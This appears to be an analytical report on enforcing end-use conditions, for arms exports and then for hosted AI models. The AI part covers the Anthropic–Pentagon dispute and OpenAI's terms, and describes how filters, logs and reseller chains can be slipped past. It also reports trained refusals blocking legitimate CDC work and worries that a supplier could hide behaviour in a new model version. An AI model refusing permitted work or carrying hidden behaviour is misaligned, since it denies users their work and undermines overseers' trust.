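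Exporting governments often ask for an end-use certificate before they allow a sale. In this document the buyer names the end user, states what the goods are for, and usually promises not to pass them on without the exporter's consent. When the US government is the seller, the buyer makes similar promises in the sales contract or in a broader agreement between the two countries.

The ally must use the devices only for authorised purposes, keep them out of unauthorised hands, and store them securely. If the agreement doesn't specify the purposes, American law supplies a list that includes internal security, legitimate self-defence and stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction. This list excludes little in practice, because governments that attack a neighbour usually claim self-defence.

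A year later the ally wants to give 50 of the devices to a friendly army next door. This would be a retransfer, in which the first recipient of arms passes them to a third party. The ally needs the State Department's written consent unless the original agreement allowed the gift. It also needs consent to scrap the devices or change their end use, according to the *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) by the Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General.

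In end-use monitoring, American officials check that the buyer is keeping the arms where it promised to and using them as promised. For most equipment, embassy officials need to check only one American-supplied item each quarter, and they do so while on other business, such as visiting a base where mechanics are repairing helicopters.

Night-vision devices get enhanced monitoring, which means officials must inspect the storage site and count the devices by serial number every year. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) explains that this treatment is for items that contain sensitive technology, are easy to divert, or could do serious damage in the wrong hands. Javelin anti-tank missiles and Stinger anti-aircraft missiles also get enhanced monitoring. The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern,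 for arms that companies sell under licence, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *End-use monitoring* makes all such exports subject to it.

An ally can lose the right to receive more American arms if it substantially violates the conditions on their use, meaning that the violation involves large quantities or has grave consequences. The ally stays ineligible until the president finds that the violation has stopped and accepts the ally's assurances that it won't happen again. But the president can allow sales to continue by certifying that a cut-off would significantly harm American security, unless Congress passes a joint resolution finding a substantial violation.

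The main penalty is therefore the loss of future supplies, and its force depends on what the buyer still needs from the seller. A country whose fighter jets depend on American spare parts has much more to lose than one that has just received its last shipment of rifles and can buy ammunition elsewhere.

### A treaty and a Swiss inspector

Under the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, a state may not authorise a transfer of arms if it knows that the buyer would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases it must first assess the risk of serious violations of the laws of war or human rights, and refuse if the risk is overriding. Exporters must also try to prevent diversion of the arms to unauthorised users. If new information emerges after approval, the treaty only encourages them to reassess.

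The Arms Trade Treaty has no inspectors, so each exporter has to find out for itself what happened to its arms. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and in 2019 announced that it did not intend to join.

Switzerland is one of the few countries besides the United States that inspect arms after delivery. In 2012 Swiss-made hand grenades turned up in Syria. Switzerland had sold them to the United Arab Emirates almost a decade earlier, and some had gone from there to Jordan. That year the Swiss government gave itself the right to send officials to check that foreign buyers still had the weapons they had bought. Inspectors can confirm that a police force's rifles are in the right armoury on the day they visit, but not where the police carried them before that.

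### What the inspectors managed to count

The war in Ukraine severely tested American monitoring of transferred weapons. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, the American embassy in Kyiv closed, just as the United States and its allies began sending thousands of sensitive weapons. American officials didn't start counting them until July, at supply hubs in neighbouring countries. They resumed limited counts inside Ukraine in October.

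Officials are supposed to count each item within 90 days of its arrival. By June 2023, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General, counts were overdue for more than $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion worth of equipment, or 59%. The auditors blamed too few staff at the supply hubs, limits on travel inside Ukraine, poor database controls, and the lack of any procedure for monitoring in a war zone before December 2022.

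The figure covers weapons whose status the United States didn't know because their counts were overdue, and those weapons weren't necessarily missing. An uncounted Javelin might have been in its crate or fired at a Russian tank months earlier. The auditors did not investigate whether anyone had diverted weapons.

By May 2024 the overdue share had fallen to 12%, worth about $200 million, even though Ukraine had received much more equipment. The DoD Office of Inspector General attributes this partly to better American procedures and partly to a rule change that let Ukrainian forces count the equipment and report the results. The soldiers could use barcode scanners, which provide better evidence than a general assurance, but officials who aren't present can't tell whether a soldier scanned a missile or a label removed from one.

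Weapons that had changed hands twice were harder to track. With American consent, some allies gave Ukraine weapons they had received from the United States. The American database had no inventory data for 30% of these items. The State and Defense Departments had no agreement on telling monitors about each approved transfer, so those in the donor country might not learn that the weapons had left, and those in Ukraine might not learn that they had arrived.

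US monitoring of arms sent to Israel also weakened during the war in Gaza. Noury (2025) reports that an audit published in December 2025 by the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had records for only 44% of the specially monitored items in Israel as of November 2024, down from 69% before the war. Officials also couldn't track 42 deliveries of more than four million munitions, because Israel had already deployed much of the equipment.

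The auditors attributed the gaps in monitoring to travel restrictions and a shortage of embassy staff, according to The Jerusalem Post. They also blamed Central Command, which runs American military operations in the region, and the agency in charge of monitoring for not noticing the gaps. The auditors rightly stressed that incomplete monitoring did not imply that Israel had misused the weapons, but it also can't show that Israel used them properly.

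In both wars, monitoring was weakest when the weapons were in heaviest use. Some of this is unavoidable, since embassy officials can't be expected to check serial numbers on the front line. But exporters should expect their information to get worse during a war, when buyers are also under the most pressure to break their promises.

### Where the bombs fell

Even a perfect inventory would not show how the ally used the weapons. Suppose it bought 100 guided bombs and has 60 left. An inspector can read the 60 serial numbers and accept a report that the air force dropped the other 40. To find out whether it dropped them on an army base or a wedding, someone would need flight records, fragments from the site or witnesses.

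The Saudi-led air campaign in Yemen made this gap obvious. GAO's *Yemen* (2022) put American military support for Saudi Arabia and the UAE at $54.6 billion or more in fiscal years 2015 to 2021. Despite many reports of harm to civilians, the State Department could not give GAO evidence that it had investigated possible unauthorised use of American equipment. According to WTOP (2022), Central Command officials told GAO they did not know how their staff in the two countries would find out how the weapons had been used in Yemen.

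The State Department disputed GAO's overall conclusion. The department's comptroller, Jeffrey Mounts, wrote that it had provided documents showing government oversight of any American arms involved in attacks on civilians. GAO read the documents and kept its conclusion.

The problem goes beyond Yemen. In a separate 2022 review, GAO found that the Defense Department had not designed its monitoring to detect unauthorised uses of arms, and recommended that the department examine whether the programme could give reasonable assurance about how arms were used. By September 2024, officials were still working with the State Department on a study. In 2023, however, the State Department introduced a procedure for reports that foreign forces had harmed civilians, possibly with American arms. Officials first establish whether an American weapon was involved and then consider whether the buyer broke its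 agreement. This approach is more promising because it starts from the harm, but it depends on someone reporting it.

American monitoring therefore mostly checks who has the weapons and how they are stored. That is a reasonable priority if the main fear is that an enemy will get hold of a Stinger missile and take it apart. But it gives little protection to people who live where the buyer is fighting, because the legitimate owner can misuse a weapon and still account for it.

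### What happens after a suspected breach

A breach leads to a penalty only if somebody investigates it. In February 2025, a Defense Department database listed 158 possible violations of the terms of American arms transfers, most of them from 2019 to 2024. GAO found that 53 were still open, and that the State Department had known about 23 of those for more than three years. For 76 of the 158, the database had no information about the progress or findings of an investigation.

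Some of the neglected incidents sound serious. In 2022 the State Department learned that an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile. The database contained the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO that he hadn't investigated it. Another official couldn't remember a report that a military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation. In the missile case, at least, the records were good enough to start an inquiry.

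Officials in the field had reasons not to report small problems. A Defense Department official said that colleagues might not report badly stored night-vision devices because they feared harming relations with the host country. In four countries, officials said they might first work with the buyer to fix a problem such as a missing lock. Fixing the lock is sensible, but when such problems go unreported, it is harder to notice that the same buyer keeps having them.

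Since 2019 the State Department has reported three violations of end-use conditions to Congress. In one, the buyer hadn't secured some equipment properly. In the other two, both in the same country, a hostile armed group was driving American-supplied vehicles. The department judged none of the violations substantial, so none triggered the rule that cuts off further arms.

It sometimes responds in other ways, and after confirming one unauthorised transfer, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars. But GAO also reviewed 12 selected incidents in 12 countries and found that American officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries during the investigations. Some of the incidents may turn out to be trivial, and a country that buys a lot of weapons has more opportunities to break a rule. Even so, the threat of losing future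 supplies seems unlikely to deter a buyer that receives new supplies before investigators reach a finding.

In one of the 12 cases, officials suspected that a country was using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department decided there was no violation because the agreement had not clearly defined how the country could use the aircraft. It told the embassy to clarify the terms.

### German rifles in Mexico

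A similar gap in the wording decided part of a German criminal case. From 2005 the arms maker Heckler & Koch supplied the Mexican government with rifles and submachine guns for the police. A central office in Mexico's defence ministry bought the weapons and resold them to individual states. The German Foreign Office expected human rights violations in some of those states. A question in the German parliament names four: Chiapas, Chihuahua, Jalisco and Guerrero.

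German officials therefore wanted to know which Mexican states would get the weapons. End-use certificates usually name only a country, but these listed the states whose police would use the weapons. According to Germany's Federal Court of Justice in BGH (2021), people working for the company prompted Mexican officials to issue certificates that left out the states that worried the Foreign Office, regardless of where the weapons were actually going.

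Between 2006 and 2009 Heckler & Koch sold weapons and accessories worth about €3.7 million that ended up in Mexican states not listed on the end-use certificates. According to BGH (2024), it shipped 1,000 rifles in May 2006 alone, and 928 of them went to two states that the German Foreign Office considered problematic. A clerical error in Mexico could not explain so large a share.

The prosecutors wanted convictions under the War Weapons Control Act, which punishes anyone who exports war weapons without a permit. The company had permits. The one from the economics ministry stated that it incorporated the applicant's declaration that the weapons were for end use "in Mexico", and the one from the export control office named "various police units in Mexico" as the users. Neither named any Mexican states. The trial court in Stuttgart concluded that the certificates naming particular states were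 a precondition for the permits but not part of their content, and the Federal Court found no legal error.

Because the rifles had stayed in Mexico, the exports were within the terms of the permits. The prosecutors also argued that a permit obtained by deception shouldn't count, but the Federal Court held that such a permit is unlawful but remains valid until the authorities withdraw it. The Foreign Trade Act treats an export on a fraudulently obtained permit like one without a permit. The War Weapons Control Act has no such rule, and the judges said any change was up to the legislature.

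The court therefore upheld convictions only under the Foreign Trade Act. DW's *Heckler & Koch to pay for illegal arms sales to Mexico* (2021) reports that two former employees received suspended sentences of 17 and 22 months. The company had to give up all the revenue from the sales, without deducting production costs. The court settled the last part of this order in March 2024, almost 18 years after the first shipments.

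Although the punishment was real, the condition didn't keep the rifles out of the states that worried the Foreign Office, and the authorities couldn't enforce it as a term of the permit. They might have been able to write the permitted states into the permits, but the court left open whether German law would have allowed that. Even then, someone would have had to check where the rifles went, and Germany didn't start a pilot program of inspections after delivery until 2015.

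The parliamentary question also alleges, citing a published investigation, that the economics ministry told Heckler & Koch it could expect approval if the four critical states no longer appeared on the certificates. If that is true, the ministry was asking for a document that would let it grant approval, and it was likely to get one whether or not the weapons' destination changed.

### Bulgarian mortar rounds in Darfur

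In November 2024, fighters allied with Sudan's government captured a convoy in North Darfur that was carrying mortar rounds to the Rapid Support Forces, the militia at war with Sudan's army. The fighters posted photos and videos that showed a serial number. Bulgaria told UN investigators that it had exported 81 mm mortar rounds with the same number to the UAE's military in 2019, according to Reuters' *UN panel investigates Emirati links to seized weapons in Darfur* (2025).

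France 24 traced mortar rounds that ended up in Sudan's Darfur region to the Bulgarian manufacturer Dunarit. Peschard (2025), in *Sudan*, writes that Dunarit's shells were sold on to International Golden Group, an Emirati company already known for diverting weapons. Novinite's *How Bulgarian Mortars Ended Up in Sudan's Darfur Desert* reports that Bulgaria's export control commission said it had authorised a sale to a country not under sanctions, and that the foreign ministry said nobody had asked its permission to re-export the rounds.

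The UAE denies arming the militia. It pointed to a UN panel's annual report that mentioned the country only for its role in peacekeeping, but the report did not discuss where the captured munitions came from. The panel had asked the UAE for the cargo lists of 15 flights from its airports to Chad, which borders Darfur. The UAE replied that the deadline was too tight and gave details of three flights carrying food, medicine and civilian vehicles. The dispute continues, and in November 2026 PassBlue's *UN Report of Emirates' Role in Sudanese War* (2026) described another long Emirati denial.

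The matching numbers are strong evidence that the rounds came from the batch Bulgaria sold to the UAE, but they don't show who moved them to Darfur, or when. If Bulgaria's account is right, somebody moved them without its required consent, and Bulgaria learned of this only because the militia hadn't fired them all and some reached people who wanted to publicise them.

Bulgaria also had no quick remedy. It could refuse further sales to the UAE, but it couldn't recover ammunition from a war zone. A buyer that can get mortar rounds from many other countries may not care much about losing one supplier. Swiss grenades sold to the UAE had already turned up in Syria, which should at least have made any exporter cautious about relying on a buyer's signature.

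### Ammunition that stayed in Germany

The requirement for consent worked as intended when Germany wanted to send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. In 2022 Germany was giving Ukraine Gepard anti-aircraft guns and had about 12,400 rounds of Swiss ammunition for them. When it bought the rounds, it had promised not to pass them on without Swiss permission. It asked for permission, and Switzerland refused.

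The Swiss government said it could not legally agree. Swiss law does not allow exports of war material to a country involved in an international armed conflict, and the law of neutrality requires Switzerland to treat both sides equally. Germany asked again later in the year and got the same answer. It kept the ammunition, though it was unhappy with the decision.

The condition could be enforced without inspecting German depots because Germany had good reasons to comply. It trades heavily with Switzerland, expects other countries to respect its own export conditions, and could hardly have hidden a delivery that its parliament and newspapers were debating. The same signed commitment would be much less reliable from a government that could act in secret and had no other business with the seller.

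Compliance kept ammunition from Ukraine, which needed it to protect its cities, and many people thought Switzerland's refusal did more harm than the retransfer would have done. Germany then paid the arms company Rheinmetall to start producing Gepard ammunition in Germany. The Swiss condition still applied to the Swiss rounds, but it no longer had much effect on what Germany could send. Other buyers may have concluded that it was safer to buy from a country with fewer conditions. An exporter that strictly enforces its conditions can lose customers and its influence over how they use their weapons.

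### Launchers that could not fire the longest-range missiles

In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had secretly altered the HIMARS rocket launchers it was giving Ukraine so that they couldn't fire long-range missiles. The launchers are trucks that normally fire either guided rockets with a range of about 80 kilometres or a larger missile, ATACMS, some versions of which can fly 300 kilometres. American officials worried that Ukraine might strike deep inside Russia and widen the war.

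If the report is right, a commander who wanted to break the condition would have needed engineers who could undo the alteration, so the limit did not depend on Ukraine's promises or on inspections. The limit also covered any ATACMS missiles that Ukraine might have received from one of the several other countries that own them.

But the alteration was not the only obstacle, because the United States also refused to supply the missiles. Ukraine would therefore have launched no long-range missiles in 2022 even if the alteration didn't work, so the lack of launches is weak evidence that it did. Ukraine's dependence on American rockets also gave it another reason not to tamper with the launchers, which would be of little use once the rockets ran out.

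The limit also lasted only as long as American policy required it. In October 2023 Ukraine fired its first ATACMS, an older, shorter-range version that the United States had supplied. Someone had either reversed the alteration or provided launchers without it. A supplier that can lift a limit when it changes its mind has a big advantage over one that has to choose between a total ban and a promise from the buyer. But the buyer has to rely on a weapon whose abilities another government can decide.

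### Which tools held?

These cases involve five tools for enforcing a condition. The buyer promises to limit who uses the arms and for what. The buyer must also get the seller's consent before passing them on. Inspectors can check whether the buyer still has the arms. The seller can withhold further supplies. A technical limit makes the forbidden use difficult even if the buyer wants it. The table shows what each tool did in the four cases, with a dash where it played no known part.

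| Case | Promise | Consent | Inspection | Continued supply | Technical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rifles in Mexico | Failed; the certificates were false | – | None that stopped the sales | Not withheld; shipments went on until 2009 | – |
| Bulgarian mortar rounds in Sudan | Probably failed; the UAE denies arming the militia | Bulgaria says nobody asked | Captured rounds revealed the transfer | No known effect | – |
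| Swiss ammunition in Germany | Held | Held; Germany asked and accepted the refusal | Not needed | Weak; Germany found another source | – |
| HIMARS launchers in Ukraine | – | – | – | Held while the United States withheld the missiles | No known failure, but no clear test |

The promise and the consent requirement worked with Germany, a buyer with a reputation to protect and little chance of hiding a breach. They failed in Mexico, where the certificates were false and both the buyer's officials and the seller's staff wanted the sale to go through. A certificate depends on the honesty of the people who sign it, and a seller's employees have little reason to question a document that gets them a licence.

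Inspections can reveal a breach of the end-use conditions but can't stop one. They are useful mainly because they support the threat of withholding supplies, so they matter much less if officials approve new sales without waiting for the findings. Withholding supplies works best for items the buyer uses up or needs to have repaired, such as rockets and jet engines, and is nearly useless for durable ones such as rifles.

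A technical limit needs the least cooperation from the buyer, but few conditions can be enforced this way. Engineers can stop a launcher from accepting a particular missile, but they can't build a rifle that works for honest police in one Mexican state and not for abusive police in another. A condition about purpose usually has to rely on the weaker tools, because the forbidden and permitted uses are physically the same act.

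### Why nobody knows how often buyers break their promises

No published figure gives the rate at which end-use conditions on arms fail, which is the share of out-of-scope use (q in the earlier formula). The closest figures come from the State Department's Blue Lantern programme. In fiscal year 2025 officials closed more than 350 checks, of which 27% were unfavourable, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

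The 27% figure doesn't measure how many buyers broke their conditions. Officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to pick out applications for possible checks, so the sample leans towards suspicious cases. They also make some checks before granting a licence, when the buyer has no weapons to misuse. The most common problem, refusal to cooperate (55 cases), is a good reason to turn down a licence but doesn't prove a violation. In another 20 cases, officials couldn't confirm that the foreign party had ordered or received the goods.

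The regional figures are even less reliable. The unfavourable share in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50% in a year, but officials started only about 16 checks there in 2025, 4% of the total, so a few cases could explain the whole change.

The 158 incidents in the Defense Department's database are no better as a measure. Some were not violations, and GAO easily found three other incidents that were missing from the database. More importantly, the count depends on how hard people look. Suppose two countries each commit 100 violations. One welcomes inspectors, who find 60, while the other keeps inspectors out, and newspapers expose five. The more open country would appear 12 times worse.

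Some of the officials who inspect foreign recipients of arms also have a reason not to find violations, because an unfavourable finding would undo their own work promoting exports. The Commerce Department oversees exports of many civilian firearms, and GAO warned in 2025 that Commerce officials might help promote American exports to a foreign firearms distributor and later have to inspect the same distributor.

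Compliance is also underreported, because it draws no attention. If a police force locks its rifles away every night for 20 years, no journalist will write about it. The four cases above became known because something unusual happened, and three of them involved either a scandal or a diplomatic row. They show how each tool can work or fail, but they are not evidence that promises fail half the time.

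A random sample would give a better estimate for possession. Suppose American officials chose 300 of the ally's 500 night-vision devices at random and found every one in its place. By the rule of 3 from drug safety, they could be fairly confident that less than about 1% were missing. This works only if the officials can reach whichever devices they choose. American officials couldn't do that in Ukraine, where the weapons nearest the front were the hardest to count and the most likely to get lost.

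Nobody has an equally simple way to check how the devices are used. The border guards might use them every night to hunt down the government's opponents and still have all 300 in their lockers at noon. To find that out, the officials would have to see the patrol records and talk to the people the guards arrested, and few governments would agree to that in return for a shipment of night-vision devices.

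## Can restrictions follow a model supplied under contract?

An arms exporter cannot monitor most of its goods after delivery. The developer of Heron 2 can enforce restrictions more easily if it sells hosted access, because it can see customers' requests and stop answering them.

### What the host can see and stop

The developer's conditions usually start as a usage policy, the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do with the model. The developer has several ways to find and stop breaches, but each misses some.

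| Tool | What it can detect or stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Nothing by itself, but it warns honest customers and gives the developer grounds to act | Anyone willing to lie |
| Identity checks | A banned customer who comes back under the same name; a company that doesn't exist | What a genuine customer does later; a borrowed or stolen login |
| Tiered access (stronger abilities for vetted customers only) | Dangerous requests from people who haven't shown a need to make them | Misuse by vetted customers and their staff |
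| Filters | Requests and answers that look harmful in themselves | Harmless-looking pieces of a harmful task |
| Logs | Patterns in weeks of requests from one account | Work split between accounts or suppliers; what happens to an answer afterwards |
| Suspension | Further use, within minutes | Anything the customer already has |

Filters also work poorly because attacks are rare. Suppose Heron 2 handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them come from people planning a cyberattack. If a filter catches 95 of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, it will flag about 10,000 innocent conversations a day, and fewer than one flag in 100 will be right. If the filter blocks everything it flags, thousands of programmers will lose an answer. If employees review the flagged conversations first, the attackers can continue in the meantime.

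The tools work better together. One request to scan a network for open ports is weak evidence of misuse, but 40 in a week, all aimed at a hospital that the customer doesn't work for, are much stronger evidence. To notice this pattern, the developer needs both the logs and a reliable record of who the customer is. Suspending the account then stops further requests, but an attack that Heron 2 has already written will still work.

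### On the customer's own network

Much of this disappears when the model runs on a network that the developer can't see into. The best public description of such an arrangement is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War). Since March 2025 the department had been using Claude Gov, versions of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

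The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also can't alter a model or shut it down after supplying it. The limits in its military usage policy were therefore purely contractual, and Anthropic had no direct way to know whether anyone was breaking them.

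Restrictions learned in training stay with the model, so a model that has learned to refuse something may still refuse it on a classified network. Such refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

The supplier also keeps some influence through later versions. Engineers can't patch Claude like ordinary software and have to train a replacement, so a customer that wants a newer model has to return to Anthropic, much as an air force returns to the manufacturer for spare parts. The Pentagon later cited this dependence as a danger.

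### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

By January 2026 Anthropic's military customers had fewer restrictions than the public. They could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence. But the military policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time the Pentagon didn't seem to mind these prohibitions. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

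That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but not those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

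Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's business, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, not as a danger to it.

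Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that the military already used Claude widely, including for intelligence analysis. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

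The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, who called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". That morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

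In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and complained that the company wanted an approval role in military decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either of the two prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander under fire would take this as giving a company a veto. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

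The other complaint in the memo was that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a software contractor, about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. A supplier without logs has to ask someone else how its model was used, and asking can look like interference.

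### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war.

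Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that Anthropic did not fall under section 3252, a law about adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a national security system.

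On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority read the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 as covering any person who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, even with good intentions. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't use old versions for ever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that they took seriously the possibility that "overly constrained" models would shut down and cause military operations to fail.

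Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on use. Bot Mutiny reports that she warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

The rulings are partly compatible because they apply different definitions, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

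| Government measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin has blocked it |
| Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic | Lin has blocked it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Lin has set it aside |
| Designation under the 2018 law | In force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

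Anthropic is therefore still barred from Pentagon work but can sell to other agencies. After the spring rulings, MeriTalk reported that defence contractors likewise could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases. The court doesn't appear to have decided by early December.

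The majority's worry about new versions has some basis. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, but testers could miss a behaviour that a supplier had deliberately hidden. That risk exists with every supplier, though, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. If the ruling stands, any company that limits military use of its model and trains the model to follow those limits could lose its defence business for doing so.

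### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the military may use its models for "all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had refused. But the models run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI operates, and not on edge devices (computers in the field, such as one on board a drone). The contract also restricts using them to "independently direct" autonomous weapons.

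The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* lists OpenAI's three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's exceptions. OpenAI argued that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies and that its own approach gave better protection.

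OpenAI has a point about enforcement. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, whereas OpenAI runs automatic filters, called classifiers, that it can update. But OpenAI seems to overstate what this achieves when it says it can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Suppose an analyst asks the model to match the names in two sets of phone records. A classifier can scan the request, but it may not be able to determine whether the people are Americans or whether a court has approved the search. Keeping models off drones is a firmer limit, though a model in the cloud could still pick targets for a separate system to attack.

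The "all lawful use" wording is weaker, and The Decoder objected that it leaves plenty of room for interpretation. Amodei had worried about surveillance partly because the law was written before AI made surveillance so easy, and a promise to obey the law doesn't help where the law has a gap. In a staff memo that later leaked, he dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone and said it didn't reflect his considered views.

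The Pentagon rejected Anthropic but accepted OpenAI, which has more technical control. OpenAI can change a filter while the military is using the model, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. If the Pentagon had mainly feared interference during an operation, OpenAI's terms should have worried it more. It seems to have cared more about who decides which uses are allowed.

### A supplier's knowledge and a government's authority

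Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. The company's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. Amodei had told the department that the limits came from knowing how these particular models behave and fail. A careful buyer would want such a warning before its weapons review. The department's own tests are a useful check on Anthropic's opinion, but the company has probably seen Claude fail in many situations that the department hasn't tried.

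Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is also partly technical, because Amodei feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the company called such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights as well. Voters, legislators and judges should decide whether it is one, and knowing how a model behaves gives its developer no special authority on the matter, although a company can still refuse to sell something for a purpose it thinks wrong.

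The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight, within the law. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces rely on. This uncertainty is a serious problem in war, when a unit may have no time to argue about what a usage policy means.

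The two sides agreed on more than their public statements suggest. Amodei accepted that private companies should have no part in operational decisions, and described his two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use. A limit differs from a veto mostly in timing. If a contract rules out a use from the start, the military can plan around the restriction and buy another model. It can't do that if officers have to phone the supplier during an operation. Anthropic's prohibitions were limits set in advance, but its reported offer to grant exceptions by phone came close to a veto, and the company would have done better not to make it.

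A government that can't accept the limits can buy from another supplier. Lin (2026) said in her March order that the department didn't have to use Anthropic's products and could switch to other suppliers, but she ruled that it was unlawful to punish the company as well.

A general permission such as "all lawful uses" may correctly describe who has authority, but the department still needs evidence for each important use.

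### Who is bound after the first sale?

Military users often get a model through an intermediary. Wei and Shu (2026) note in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that Anthropic joined with Palantir in 2024 to bring Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies on Amazon's cloud. The companies running such platforms agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. But a contract generally binds only its parties, so a restriction reaches the next holder only if someone writes it into the next contract, in what lawyers call a flow-down clause. The Pentagon used the same device against Anthropic when it told its offices to write the ban on Claude into all their current and future contracts.

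In an invented example, the developer of Heron 2 sells access to a cloud reseller. The reseller sells that access to a software company that makes a booking assistant for clinics, and one of the clinics breaks the usage policy.

| Holder | Who can enforce the developer's terms against it | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud reseller | The developer, under its own contract | The reseller's total traffic, and single requests if the contract allows |
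| Software company | The reseller, if it passed the terms on | Perhaps only the reseller's account |
| Clinic | The software company, if it passed the terms on | Requests with no clinic's name attached |
| Someone who buys the clinic's login | Nobody, by contract | Requests that seem to come from the clinic |

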